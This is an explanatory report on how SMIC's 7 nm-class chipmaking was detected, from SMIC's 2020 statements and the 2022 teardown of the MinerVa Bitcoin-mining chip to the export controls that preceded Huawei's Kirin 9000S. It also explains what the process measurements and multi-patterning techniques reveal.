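# The 2023 Kirin 9000S discovery and the lag in detecting Chinese chip-process advances

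## What a process name means and what a finished chip reveals

In late August 2023 the Chinese company Huawei began selling a new phone, the Mate 60 Pro. Its specifications advertised satellite calls but gave no information on the processor's power, according to the Reuters story in Inquirer Business, *Teardown of Huawei's new phone shows China's chip breakthrough* (2023). Within days a Canadian laboratory, TechInsights, had taken one apart and identified the processor, the Kirin 9000S, as a 7-nanometre-class chip made by China's SMIC. The discovery worried Western governments, which had restricted chipmaking equipment to hold Chinese factories at the 14 nm generation or older.

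Chip design and chip manufacturing are mostly separate businesses. HiSilicon, Huawei's design arm, designs the Kirin phone processors as well as server and AI chips, and a foundry manufactures them. Huawei was one of the biggest customers of Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest foundry, until US export controls ended that business in late 2020, as Ahmad and Wagner (2026) recount in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* Huawei then fell back on 4G-only versions of processors from the American firm Qualcomm. SMIC, China's leading foundry, calls the processes that followed its 14 nm process N+1, N+2 and N+3, and it made the Kirin 9000S on N+2. TechInsights is an independent firm that buys finished products, takes them apart (a teardown), measures the chips in its Ottawa laboratory and sells the results to subscribers.

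### How "7 nm" became a label

A process, or node, is a manufacturing recipe for chips, and its name was once a measurement. Through the 1970s and 1980s, as the journalist Samuel K. Moore explains in *The Node Is Nonsense*, the number stood for two dimensions that happened to be about equal. One was the length of the transistor's gate, the electrode that switches the current on and off. The other was the metal half-pitch, half the distance from the start of one wire to the start of the next. Each generation shrank both by about 30 percent, and since 0.7 × 0.7 is roughly a half, about twice as many transistors fit in the same area.

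In the mid-1990s chipmakers began shrinking gates faster than everything else, and the "130 nm" generation had 70 nm gates. By 2011 Intel's 22 nm process had gates 26 nm long, a half-pitch of 40 nm and silicon fins 8 nm wide, so no main dimension matched the name. The numbers in the names still kept falling by the usual factor. Transistors of the 7 nm generation have gates of about 15 nm, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Experts Invent a New Way to Track Semiconductor Technology*. EDACafe (2020), citing that year's industry roadmap, noted that the "5 nm" generation would be an 18 nm generation by the older definition.

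Each manufacturer also picks its own names. Intel renamed one of its 10 nm processes "Intel 7" in 2021 because it considered the process comparable to what TSMC sold as 7 nm, and SMIC's names N+1 and N+2 contain no nanometre figure. Calling a chip 7-nanometre-class therefore means that its transistors and wiring have dimensions close to those that TSMC, Samsung and others sell under that name, which someone has to check by measuring the chip.

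### The dimensions behind the label

In a modern transistor, current runs through a thin upright ridge of silicon, the fin, and the gate lies across it. Layers of metal wiring sit above the transistors, with the finest at the bottom. Pitch is the centre-to-centre distance between neighbouring repeated features, and three pitches matter most here: fin pitch, gate pitch, and the smallest metal pitch. Designers assemble circuits from standard cells, small ready-made blocks of transistors that sit in rows of fixed height. The row height is the pitch of the second wiring layer multiplied by the number of wires that fit across the row. For N7, TSMC's first 7 nm process, this is 40 nm × 6 = 240 nm. The last measure is the area of the SRAM bitcell, the circuit that stores one bit of on-chip memory. A chip has millions of these cells, and manufacturers pack them as tightly as the process allows.

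The typical values below are from TSMC's processes. Those for 16 nm, TSMC's counterpart to other firms' 14 nm, come from WikiChip, a reference site on chip technology. Those for N7 come from WikiChip's page on 7 nm, and those for N5 come from its *5 nm lithography process* and Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm*.

| Dimension | 14 nm class (TSMC 16 nm) | 7 nm class (TSMC N7) | 5 nm class (TSMC N5) |
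|---|---|---|---|
| Fin pitch | 48 nm | 30 nm | 28 nm |
| Gate pitch | 90 nm | 57 nm | 51 nm |
| Smallest metal pitch | 64 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
| Standard-cell height (densest cells) | – | 240 nm | 210 nm |
| SRAM bitcell area (densest cells) | 0.074 µm² | 0.027 µm² | 0.021 µm² |

Every dimension shrinks by more than a third between the 14 and 7 nm classes, so no plausible measuring error could confuse the two. Firms differ within a class, but by less than this. Chipworks (2015), another teardown laboratory, measured a gate pitch of about 78 nm in a Samsung 14 nm phone chip, compared with TSMC's 90 nm, but both are well above the 57 nm of the 7 nm class. Telling 7 from 5 nm is harder. Fin pitch is almost useless for this, because the two classes differ by only 2 nm and published values for a single process vary by more than that. WikiChip lists 30 nm for N7, while Ahmad and Wagner give 33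 nm as the usual figure and measured 34 nm in N6, a later TSMC process with the same basic dimensions. Metal pitch and bitcell area separate the two classes much better.

No single dimension is enough to judge a process. SMIC's later N+3 has a tighter bottom wiring layer than the Intel processors now shipping on the far more advanced 18A process, yet it is only about as dense as N6. This is presumably why TechInsights relied on several dimensions for the Kirin 9000S, including gate pitch, fin pitch and the pitches of the lower metal layers. Measuring these under a microscope can settle a dispute over which process made a chip, but speed tests cannot. Sohail's *Kirin 9000S Was Made On Older 14nm Process, Says Research Firm Executive* reports one such dispute, in which a research executive held that the Kirin 9000S was a 14 nm chip that special techniques had brought close to 7 nm performance.

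Measurement can also correct what manufacturers publish, or what others infer from it. The usual formula for logic density takes two common circuits, a small gate with 4 transistors and a larger one, a scan flip-flop, with 32, and weights them 60 to 40:

density = 0.6 × (4 ÷ area of the small gate) + 0.4 × (32 ÷ area of the flip-flop)

In N7, the small gate is four gate pitches wide and the flip-flop is twenty, and both are 240 nm tall. Their densities are 73 and 117 million transistors per square millimetre, respectively, or 91 million after weighting. TSMC announced that N5 improved density by about 1.8 times but did not publish the cell dimensions. Outsiders multiplied the N7 density by the announced improvement and for years repeated the result, 171 million. Angstronomics then measured cell height and gate pitch on microscope images of a finished Apple processor and calculated 138 million,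 only 1.5 times the N7 density. TSMC had based its claim on the layout of a complete processor core, which is a legitimate but different comparison.

### Printing lines finer than the light allows

Lithography prints a chip's patterns. A machine shines light through a mask (a stencil of one layer) onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating, and chemical steps then carve the pattern into the material beneath. Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer features. The most advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193 nm light and can print 38 nm features, according to ASML's *Light and lasers*. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and export restrictions have kept SMIC from getting them.

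A 38 nm line with a 38 nm gap makes a pitch of 76 nm, which is the pitch TSMC chose for the finest N7 layers it prints in one exposure. Finer pitches need multi-patterning, which builds one layer's pattern in several steps.

The simplest version splits the layer between two masks, each with every other line, and exposes them one after the other. This is difficult because the second exposure has to land precisely between the lines of the first, an alignment known as overlay (EE Journal, 2014). If it lands slightly off, the gaps between wires become uneven, and so do the wires' electrical properties.

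Self-aligned patterning avoids part of this problem by letting a deposited film, instead of a second exposure, set the spacing. The article *Self-aligned quadruple patterning to meet requirements for fins with high density* describes one such process for fins:

1. A DUV machine prints lines at a pitch of 90 nm, and etching turns them into temporary ridges, called mandrels.
2. A thin, even film of silicon dioxide goes over everything. A plasma etch then clears it from the flat surfaces and leaves it standing on the ridges' side walls. These remnants are the spacers.
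3. A second plasma removes the ridges. Each ridge has left two spacers behind, so the pitch is now 45 nm. Double patterning stops here.
4. For quadruple patterning the first spacers define a new set of ridges, which get spacers of their own. Once these ridges are gone too, the pitch is 22.5 nm.
5. Etching carries the pattern down into the silicon, and the lines become fins.

By this arithmetic, DUV light can reach a pitch of about 38 nm with double patterning and 19 nm with quadruple patterning. TSMC designed N7 around the 38 nm limit. It kept the pitch of the finest wires at 40 nm so that double patterning was enough, and used quadruple patterning only for the fins. The 28 nm wire pitch of N5 is too fine for double patterning, and TSMC used EUV for those wires.

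The extra steps are expensive. Spacers produce only long parallel lines, so further masks have to cut them where the circuit needs them to stop. In *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, chentfred reconstructs a metal layer from an SMIC patent application. One mask starts the pattern, and up to four more may be needed to finish it, each aligned to within a few nanometres with what is already on the wafer. WikiChip estimates that N7 takes about 87 masks, and that N5 would have taken about 115 without EUV but takes about 81 with it. Every added mask costs money and machine time, and is another chance to spoil the wafer. If, for illustration, each of the 28 extra masks between 87 and 115 ruined half a percent of the chips, together they would ruin about 13 percent.

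Multi-patterning also leaves traces that a laboratory can find years later. If the ridges come out slightly too wide or too narrow, the widths of the finished lines or gaps vary in a pattern that repeats every two after double patterning and every four after quadruple patterning. Ahmad and Wagner used these patterns to work out how SMIC and TSMC had patterned individual layers. They declined to say which layers, if any, TSMC had printed with EUV, because their cross-sections showed the number of patterning steps but not the wavelength of the light.

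By 2023 it was publicly known that 7 nm chips could be made without EUV. TSMC had been mass-producing N7 with only DUV machines since April 2018, as Shilov (2018) reported in *TSMC: First 7nm EUV Chips Taped Out*, and HiSilicon was among the first to design a phone chip for it. Intel had also used only DUV for its comparable process. In *China’s SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*, a TechInsights commentary on the Mate 60 Pro, James attributed the belief that 7 nm requires EUV to supposition by the press and politicians. These examples did not settle whether SMIC could do it. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, had also planned to start 7 nm production with DUV but gave up in August 2018, citing cost.

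### From development to volume production

A new process starts as a development project in which engineers run test chips, usually large blocks of SRAM, because a faulty bit is easy to locate. Meanwhile, customers prepare designs and send the finished ones to the foundry, a step called tape-out. In the next stage, risk production, the foundry makes real designs in small numbers while it is still adjusting and qualifying the process. Customers mostly want engineering samples at this point, and they get weaker guarantees on yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work (SemiWiki, an industry site, describes this stage more fully). Advanced processes typically spend 12 to 24 months in risk production, according to TrendForce, a market research firm. The first commercial shipments follow, and the foundry reaches volume production as it adds machines and wafers.

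N7 went through these stages in public. In early 2017 TSMC announced a yield of 76 percent on a test memory, with risk production due the following month and the first customer tape-out in May, as DV Hardware reported in *TSMC to use EUV for enhanced version of its 7nm process*. Volume production followed in April 2018, and the first mass-market phones with N7 chips went on sale that September. Even with an open company and an eager customer, about 17 months passed between the start of risk production and the point when outsiders could buy a phone with an N7 chip and cut it open. Whether outsiders found a process "late" therefore depends on which of these dates the delay is measured from.

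### Capability, yield and volume

Discussion in 2023 conflated three questions: whether SMIC had a 7 nm-class process, whether the process yielded well, and how many wafers SMIC was running on it. One working chip shows that SMIC had the process, but it is very little evidence about yield, since the chips that failed never left the factory.

Yield figures are hard to interpret even when a company publishes them, because yield depends on chip size. During risk production of N5, TSMC reported an average yield of 80 percent for a small test chip, and AnandTech's *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020* pointed out that the yield would be much lower for a chip the size of a phone processor. In the simplest model, where defects fall on the wafer at random, a chip with five times the area made on the same process yields 0.8 to the fifth power, or 33 percent.

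James thought that making 7 nm chips without EUV meant longer production times and probably lower yields. Production takes longer because working without EUV requires extra steps. Lower yields are less certain, at least for a foundry with TSMC's experience. When TSMC (2019) introduced EUV in a variant of its 7 nm process, it announced yields similar to those of the original, DUV-only N7. Poor yield at SMIC would therefore have reflected SMIC itself or the particular design of N+2, and nobody could have inferred it from the lack of EUV machines. Poor yield would not have ruled out production either because, as James also noted, a state that wants chips for national security can ignore the profit motive.

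Processes with similar dimensions can differ greatly in output. Samsung's first 4 nm process came within one percent of N5's density, by Angstronomics' calculation, but arrived 16 months later, at much lower volumes and with low reported yields. Sales of the finished product do not reveal the yield either, because a manufacturer can make up for a low yield by processing more wafers. TechInsights measured the Kirin 9000S at 107 square millimetres, small enough for roughly 600 to fit on a standard 300 mm wafer. A million working processors would then take about 2,400 wafers at a yield of 70 percent and about 5,600 at 30 percent. The phones would be identical in both cases, so a laboratory that bought a few of them could not determine the yield.

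## 2020 to 2022: SMIC's own statements and the Bitcoin-mining chip

SMIC began publicly describing the successor to its 14 nm process three and a half years before the Mate 60 Pro went on sale. In its results for the last quarter of 2019, SMIC (2020) announced that 14 nm, its first generation of FinFET (transistors with upright fins), had entered mass production and brought in 1 percent of wafer revenue. The company was already talking to customers about a second generation. On the conference call of 14 February 2020, a Credit Suisse analyst asked whether this next process, N+1, was in the range of Samsung's and TSMC's 7 nm or more like an 8 or 10 nm process.

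Liang Mong Song, one of SMIC's two chief executives, answered the question. He had worked on advanced processes at TSMC and Samsung and led the same work at SMIC. According to Alpha Spread's *Earnings Call Transcript*, he said N+1 delivered 20 percent more performance than SMIC's own 14 nm process, used 57 percent less power, and needed 63 percent less area for logic circuits and 55 percent less for a whole processor. A typical 7 nm process improved performance by about 35 percent, and Liang called the difference in performance the only gap. He said of N+1's power and scalability (how far the circuits shrink), "you can call it very close to 7".

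Liang said the lower performance was deliberate. N+1 was a low-cost process that needed about ten fewer masks than a normal 7 nm one. N+2 would match N+1 in power and scalability but perform better and cost more. SMIC did not plan to use EUV for either process, but it would switch a few layers of N+2 to EUV if a machine became available. The first N+1 design had taped out in the last quarter of 2019, and Liang expected limited production in the last quarter of 2020.

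### How the trade press read the figures

The English-language trade press reported the figures in March, with some details changed. Gu (2020), in *SMIC Graduating from 14nm to Something Sort of Akin to 7nm*, called reports of a coming SMIC 7 nm process incorrect, though understandable given the comparisons SMIC was making. Shilov (2020), in AnandTech's *SMIC Details Its N+1 Process Technology*, reported that SMIC itself wanted to make clear that N+1 was not a 7 nm technology. Both were fair readings of what Liang had said about performance.

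But Shilov also wrote that N+2 would use EUV, nearly the opposite of Liang's answer. US restrictions were reportedly keeping SMIC from installing the EUV machine it had ordered, so anyone who relied on the AnandTech article had good reason to think that N+2, the process later used for the Kirin 9000S, would never arrive. A correct account was available in English by October, when CnTechPost's *SMIC achieves breakthrough in 7nm process* (2020) reported that SMIC planned both processes without EUV and would switch N+2 to EUV only once the equipment was ready.

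Several outlets, including CnTechPost, reported Liang as saying that N+1 resembled 7 nm in "power and stability", though stability is not a usual yardstick for a process. The transcript also has "stability" once, but Liang repeats the comparison a few sentences later as "power and scalability", so "stability" was probably a mishearing. The error hid the most useful part of his answer, which was that N+1 packed circuits about as densely as a 7 nm process, a claim that a laboratory can check on a finished chip.

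Outsiders disagreed about which node N+1 matched. A Chinese broker's note on SMIC's half-year results, *先进工艺稳定推进，成熟工艺获利持续提升* (2020), and Clarke's *SMIC doesn't know whether co-CEO will resign* both put it at about 10 nm. Chinese analysts called it 8 nm or an early, slow variant of 7 nm, according to Zafar's *Chinese SMIC Finishes Tape Out Of Its First Stage 7nm Equivalent Node*. Outsiders had no chip to measure, so they could not settle the question.

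N+1 stayed roughly on schedule. In September 2020 SMIC told investors that it was introducing the process to customers and expected small-scale trial production by the end of the year. Gizmochina's *SMIC commences small-scale trial production of its second-gen N+1 process* (2020) reported that in early December, when an investor asked about progress on 7 nm products, SMIC hinted that trial production of its second-generation FinFET process had started.

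The chip designer Innosilicon, an SMIC customer, had already announced in October that it had taped out and tested a chip on N+1 and that all its functions had worked on the first attempt. Innosilicon makes chips for mining cryptocurrency and said it had been investing in N+1 since 2019, according to Notebookcheck's *China is catching up*. Mining hardware was therefore the obvious place to look for the first N+1 chips.

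### The Liang letter and the annual report

The most specific statement of 2020 came out of a dispute over a board appointment. On 15 December, SMIC's *Appointment of Executive Director, Vice Chairman and Member of Strategic Committee* (2020) announced that Chiang Shang-yi was joining as vice chairman. Chiang had run research and development at TSMC when Liang worked there. Chinese media then published a letter to the board under Liang's name. The writer complained that he had not known about the appointment until a phone call on 9 December, and said he would resign once the board and shareholders had approved it.

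In the letter, he listed his achievements. According to the full translation in Zafar's *SMIC & Chinese Pursuit of Latest 5nm Chip Process Will Be Gutted*, he wrote that SMIC's 28 nm, 14 nm, 12 nm and N+1 processes had all entered mass production. The development of 7 nm was complete, and risk production would follow in April 2021. Work on the eight hardest technologies for 5 and 3 nm was under way, but full development had to wait for an EUV machine.

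The evidence for the resignation threat is good. SMIC's stock-exchange filing the next day, *有關執行董事及聯合首席執行官可能辭任的公告及復牌* (2020), stated that the company knew of Liang's wish to resign on certain conditions and was checking his real intention with him. This agrees with the letter, in which the resignation depends on Chiang's approval. The letter is probably genuine, but the evidence for its sentence about 7 nm is thinner, because it comes from copies in the press and SMIC did not confirm the text. Bloomberg's report in Fortune, *Shares of China's chief chipmaker plunge after co-CEO departs without warning* (2020), attributed the letter to online media and noted that Liang could not immediately be reached. Pan's *China's No 1 chipmaker SMIC gives ex-TSMC veteran top role* relied on Chinese outlets that had seen the letter.

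In its *Annual Report 2020*, published on 31 March 2021, SMIC did not mention a 7 nm process but wrote that its second-generation FinFET technology had "entered risk production". SMIC had used "second-generation FinFET" for N+1 in its replies to investors, so it almost certainly meant N+1 here too. Liang's letter listed N+1 and 7 nm separately, so its "7 nm" was probably N+2. If so, N+1 was in risk production by March 2021 and N+2 was due to reach that stage in April.

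The two statements were easy to confuse. *SMIC Bought Disgruntled Chief $3 Million Housing Unit Before His Protest* (Zafar, 2021) put the annual report's line about risk production next to Liang's promise about 7 nm, apparently treating both as references to the same process. That reading has some basis. Liang had described N+1 and N+2 as equally dense, so SMIC could have counted both as second-generation.

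According to the letter, N+1 was in mass production in December 2020, but SMIC's annual report had it only in risk production the following March. By the company's definition in the same report, mass production begins only once risk production has brought the results up to the required standard, so the letter put N+1 at least one stage ahead of the official account. Its author was defending his record and asking for a "fair evaluation", so he may have exaggerated, or he may have used "mass production" loosely. Either way, the discrepancy is a reason to treat his April date for N+2 with some caution.

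The annual report used vague terms but included some useful technical details. SMIC disclosed that it formed the second-generation fins by self-aligned quadruple patterning, which it had never used for fins before. Double patterning is enough for the fins of a 14 nm-class process, so SMIC probably would not have paid for the extra steps unless its new fins were much closer together. SMIC also reported a low-voltage version for use at 0.33 and 0.35 volts. Those voltages are far too low to run a phone processor at full speed, but they suit a mining chip because electricity is its owner's main cost.

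Most coverage of the letter was about people, not chips. Fortune's story covered SMIC's share price, which fell by almost 10 percent at one point, and Liang's importance to the company. Analysts at the broker Bernstein warned that SMIC's technology might suffer a setback if he left. Neither Fortune's story nor Chen's *SMIC co-CEO Liang Mongsong departs as the company hires former TSMC exec* mentioned 7 nm or the April date, although Chen quoted other parts of the letter. Liang stayed at SMIC. Patterson (2021) reported in *SMIC Management Shakeup Continues* that Chiang resigned in November 2021 and that Liang gave up his board seat the same day but remained co-chief executive.

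### The MinerVa machine

On 5 April 2021, five days after the date of SMIC's annual report, Compute North, a Minnesota firm that provided services to cryptocurrency miners, recommended a Bitcoin-mining machine called the MinerVa MV7 Pro. Its notice, which Asia Times quoted the following year, described the machine as using "the latest SMIC 7nm chip". The machine had supposedly been available only to private industrial clients until then, and was now going on sale worldwide. BeInCrypto's *Top 5 cryptocurrency mining hardware for 2021* (2021) used the same wording and listed a speed of 100 trillion hashes (guesses at the solution to Bitcoin's puzzle) per second and a power draw of 3,400 watts.

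Little is known about the maker, MinerVa Semiconductor. Asia Times found that it was registered in Canada with three Chinese directors, one of them at an address in Henan province, and that the "About Us" page of its website was blank. An unfamiliar company's sales pitch is poor evidence of how advanced a process is, especially when analysts were calling that process anything from 7 to 10 nm. But anyone who saw the pitch could have bought the chip and cut it open, fifteen months before a laboratory published its analysis of one.

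MinerVa gave a later date for the chip than the notice implies. The company said production had been running since July 2021, and it added the product to its website that September, according to SemiAnalysis' *China's SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs*. If production only began in July, private clients could not have had finished machines before April. The published dates are compatible with two explanations. Compute North's notice may have been premature, or the early machines may have contained chips from trial and risk production, which would fit SMIC's statements of December 2020 and March 2021.

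TechInsights bought the product on the open market and announced its first finding in July 2022. Each machine had 360 of the chips on three boards, and each chip measured 19.3 square millimetres. In *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner*, TechInsights wrote only that SMIC "appears to have used 7nm technology". According to its brief, as quoted by SemiAnalysis, the first images suggested "a close copy" of TSMC's 7 nm process. After a second round of analysis, TechInsights published *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment*, which reported many similarities to TSMC's process and called SMIC's a 7 nm technology without qualification.

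SemiAnalysis called the process N+2, but TechInsights identified it as N+1 in the comparison and in the listing for its detailed report, *MinerVa Semiconductor MINERVA7 Bitcoin ASIC SMIC N+1 7 nm FinFET Advanced CMOS*. N+1 also fits better with the timing and SMIC's low-voltage version.

The laboratory did not find dense memory in the chip. The first announcement said the chip "may be leading to a true 7nm process" with scaled logic and memory bitcells. Asia Times quoted the brief's fuller explanation that Bitcoin miners need very little memory, and that the chip looked like a low-volume stepping stone with the logic of a standard 7 nm product but not the memory. Because the chip had almost no SRAM, it could not show whether SMIC was able to produce millions of bitcells close to the 0.027 square micrometres of N7, but neither did it show that SMIC had failed at anything.

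Abt, writing for TechInsights in *SMIC's Next Generation Process*, explained that the analysis showed the chip's structures, materials and dimensions but could not identify the machines that had produced them. Abt expected SMIC's production capability to be "very limited", given the difficulty of making 7 nm chips without EUV. SemiAnalysis expected that SMIC should be able to reach very large volumes over time, because almost all the equipment it used for 14 nm also worked for 7 nm. Both forecasts relied on general knowledge of the industry, since analysis of the chip provided no evidence of production volume.

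### Was it a 7 nm process?

The semiconductor analyst Scotten Jones set out the arguments that September. TechInsights sells the exact pitches, so Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, described them only by comparison:

| Feature | SMIC mining chip | TSMC 10 nm | TSMC first 7 nm (N7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin pitch | looser than TSMC 10 nm | – | tighter than SMIC's |
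| Gate pitch and second-layer metal pitch | same as TSMC 10 nm | – | tighter than SMIC's |
| Standard-cell height | 6 wires | 8.25 wires | 6 wires |
| Break between cells | single | – | double |
| Logic density (million transistors per mm²) | 89 | – | 91 |

The evidence against a 7 nm label is that none of the pitches is tighter than in TSMC's 10 nm process. Jones found the wide gate pitch especially telling. The gate pitch has to accommodate the gate, the electrical contact beside it and the insulating spacers between them. Shrinking the gate causes leakage, shrinking the contact raises its resistance, and thinner spacers let the gate and the contact interfere with each other. Chipmakers often widen the gate pitch to recover performance, and Jones suspected that SMIC had been forced to do so. This would be consistent with Liang's admission that N+1 was slower than a true 7 nm process.

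The argument for the label is based on how SMIC arranged its transistors. Its standard cells are six wires high, a height that TSMC reached at 7 nm and Samsung only at 5 nm. SMIC also separates neighbouring cells with one dummy gate instead of two, a technique called a single diffusion break, which TSMC adopted only in its second-generation 7 nm process.

These two features account for most of the increase in density. Shortening the cells from 8.25 wires to 6 fits 37 percent more rows into the same area. The single break makes every cell one gate pitch narrower. In the usual density formula, the small gate then takes three gate pitches instead of four and the flip-flop 19 instead of 20, which adds about 19 percent. Together, the two features increase density by more than 60 percent without any finer printing.

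The formula also roughly indicates the pitches that Jones withheld. If he used it for his figure of 89 million, SMIC's gate pitch multiplied by its wire pitch was about 2,760 square nanometres. For N7 the product is 57 × 40 = 2,280, so SMIC's basic grid was about a fifth looser.

Jones concluded that SMIC had a 7 nm "class" process and an acceptable alternative to the established ones. TechInsights had argued similarly. Clarke reports in *SMIC process is 7nm, says Tech Insights* that the laboratory classed the process as 7 nm because of the height and width of its standard cells, while acknowledging its relaxed pitches. Clarke pointed out that TechInsights' free documents omitted the pitch of the first metal layer, one of the defining dimensions. The disagreement was over what "7 nm" should mean. N+1 is a 10 nm process with clever cells if classified by its pitches, but a 7 nm process if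 classified by transistors per square millimetre. Density matters more to a customer who wants to fit a given circuit onto a chip.

The measured density also agrees well with what Liang told analysts in February 2020, so SMIC had in effect announced the density of N+1 more than two years before outsiders measured it. A 63 percent cut in logic area multiplies density by 2.7, so 89 million transistors per square millimetre on N+1 implies 33 million on SMIC's 14 nm process, a normal value for that class. In the transcript, the area falls "to" 63 percent, but this would imply 56 million, far too many for a 14 nm-class process.

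Jones disagreed that SMIC had simply copied TSMC. SMIC may have adopted elements of N7, but all its pitches were looser and its single diffusion break was ahead of TSMC's first version. TechInsights found many similarities, which is compatible with Jones's view because two processes can share materials and construction steps but differ in their dimensions. TechInsights was also impressed by SMIC's speed. By its count, SMIC went from 14 nm to 7 nm in two years, while TSMC took three years from 16 nm and Samsung took five from 14 nm.

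### From a mining chip to a phone processor

Even if N+1 was a 7 nm-class process, the MinerVa chip was little evidence of whether SMIC could make a modern phone processor, partly because the chip was so small. The Kirin 9000S, at 107 square millimetres, has about five and a half times its area. If defects fall at random, a process that yields 90 percent of mining chips would yield about 56 percent of chips the size of the Kirin. At a yield of 50 percent, which might still be tolerable for a mining chip, only about 2 percent of the larger chips would work. TechInsights could not tell which of these situations SMIC was in.

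Mining chips also tolerate manufacturing flaws unusually well. They consist mostly of many copies of one circuit that computes hashes. If a few copies are faulty, the chip can keep mining slightly more slowly, and an occasional wrong hash only wastes one guess among trillions. TechInsights noted that the application is less sensitive to process variation, the small differences between transistors that are meant to be identical. A phone processor combines many different circuits, such as processor cores, graphics, a camera pipeline and often a modem, and most of them have to work at the advertised speed on every chip sold.

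A phone processor also keeps several megabytes of data in on-chip SRAM. Each megabyte takes more than eight million bitcells, which are among the first structures to fail when transistors vary too much. SMIC probably had working bitcells on its test chips by 2022, but no product known to contain an N+1 chip had them, so outsiders could not measure them.

It was also unclear whether SMIC could get design support for phone processors. These generally use processor cores licensed from the British company Arm, which offers versions tuned to a particular foundry's process. Clarke reported TechInsights' view that US sanctions might have blocked this support for SMIC, which would have limited the range of chips it could make at 7 nm. A customer with its own experienced designers, as Huawei had in HiSilicon, might have managed with less outside help, but the MinerVa chip was not evidence either way,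 because a mining chip does not need Arm's cores.

The volumes could have been very small. About 3,500 chips of 19.3 square millimetres fit on a 300 mm wafer, enough for almost ten mining machines if every chip works. A thousand machines would need roughly 100 wafers at a perfect yield and 200 at a yield of 50 percent. By the end of 2020, SMIC had reached its target FinFET capacity of 15,000 wafers a month, so it could have supplied MinerVa from a pilot operation. By contrast, a phone that sells in the millions needs thousands of wafers even at a good yield.

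None of this was evidence that SMIC would fail at the next step. With this chip, SMIC had already printed the fine features, connected them into working logic, and sold the result. Jones thought the simplest way forward was to tighten the pitches to those of TSMC's N7 while keeping the six-wire cells and the single diffusion break. That would produce a second-generation 7 nm process, or even a 6 nm one, without EUV, and Jones considered it a reasonable goal for SMIC for 2023.

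## October 2022 to August 2023: what outsiders expected before the phone

On 7 October 2022, a few weeks after Jones outlined SMIC's next step, the US government adopted export rules meant to push the company backward.

### What the rules denied SMIC

SMIC had been on the US Entity List, which names companies whose suppliers need an American export licence, since December 2020. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles these licences, had said it would normally refuse them for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below. This policy blocked little besides EUV machines, according to *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Chipmakers can reuse most of their 14 nm equipment at 10 nm and below, sometimes more than 90 percent of it, so hardly any machine was unique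 to the newer processes. Between November 2020 and April 2021, the department approved 188 licences for SMIC's suppliers, worth nearly $42 billion. Industry sources told CSIS that the department typically refused applications for SMIC's most advanced factories only after August 2021.

Washington once aimed to keep China a constant distance behind the leading edge, an approach that CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China’s Domestically Produced High-End Chip* calls the "sliding scale". The Biden administration dropped this approach in September 2022, and the October rules set a fixed threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) defined the threshold for logic chips as FinFET or newer transistors at "16nm or 14nm, or below".

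The full text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), covered much more than new machines. It created a short list of advanced equipment that nobody could ship to China without a licence. More importantly for SMIC, sellers needed a licence for any item under US export law, even a spare part, if they knew it was going to a Chinese factory that made chips beyond the threshold. Americans also needed a licence to support such a factory, even if they only serviced foreign-made machines there. The bureau would review licence applications for Chinese-owned factories with a presumption of denial.

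In practice, the October 2022 US rules cut off American supplies to SN1 and SN2, SMIC's two advanced factories in Shanghai, but did not affect the machines SMIC had already installed. US firms could still sell equipment to SMIC's 28 nm factories, and Japanese and Dutch restrictions took effect only in July and September 2023. The rules therefore depended on SN1 and SN2 deteriorating without American parts and maintenance. After Huawei launched its phone, Gregory Allen of CSIS told The Wire China that the phone had challenged this assumption.

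### What officials and analysts predicted

The bureau was cautious in public about what the controls would achieve. In its press release, it promised to restrict China's ability to "manufacture advanced semiconductors", but it did not name a process that SMIC would be unable to run. Alan Estevez, the official in charge, spoke of keeping "sensitive technologies with military applications" from China's military and security services. The 14 nm threshold does not show what officials believed about SMIC either, since it would cover a 7 nm production line as well as a 14 nm one.

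Outside analysts made bolder claims about the rules. In *Biden’s Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet*, Sheehan (2022) wrote on 27 October that they "aim to fatally undermine" Chinese chip fabrication, though he left open whether they would work. CSIS's *Seismic Shift* said the rules were intended to limit Chinese microelectronics "for the foreseeable future". Allen went further in CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, published the same month, writing that Washington was trying to "actively degrade" Chinese technology below its current level and put SMIC's 14 nm line out of business. He called the restrictions a "devastating blow" to China's makers of advanced chips, but warned that China had been hoarding equipment and that the consequences were still unclear.

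Allen described the route that Huawei would take. A Chinese company could design a chip in China with older, pirated American software and have a Chinese factory make it. He thought the new rules had closed this route too.

His paper also dated SMIC's mass production of 14 nm chips to 2022, eight years after Intel's. SMIC had announced it for the last quarter of 2019, five years after Intel's. The error may have come from Chinese state media. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, quoted a September 2022 report in which Shanghai officials listed 14 nm mass production among the city's achievements. The paper, a detailed account of the new policy, therefore described 14 nm as a level SMIC had only just reached, three months after TechInsights had found a 7 nm-class SMIC chip. A year later, CSIS's analysis of the Huawei phone had SMIC selling 7 nm chips by July 2022 at the latest.

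The October 2022 DIGITIMES article opened with the TechInsights finding, but anyone who looked up SMIC in the industry table at the end would have found it listed at 14 nm. The table covered volume production, so leaving out a process known only from a mining chip was defensible.

US intelligence agencies gave their public view in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *2023 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2023), released on 8 March. As quoted by Defense One (2023), it said China planned dozens of new chip factories by 2024, most of them for "older, more mature technologies". According to Export Compliance Daily's *Export Controls Could Cause China to Lead in ‘Lower-Capability’ Chip Tech* (2023), the agencies also warned that the export controls could lead China to dominate the market for less capable chips. Both statements focused on less advanced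 chips, though neither ruled out an advanced production line in Shanghai.

### SMIC says less

SMIC was meanwhile publishing less about its processes. Its results for the first quarter of 2022, released on 12 May, broke down revenue by region, service, application and wafer size, but no longer by process (SMIC 2022). The change came two months before TechInsights announced its finding and five months before the US rules, so neither event can have prompted it.

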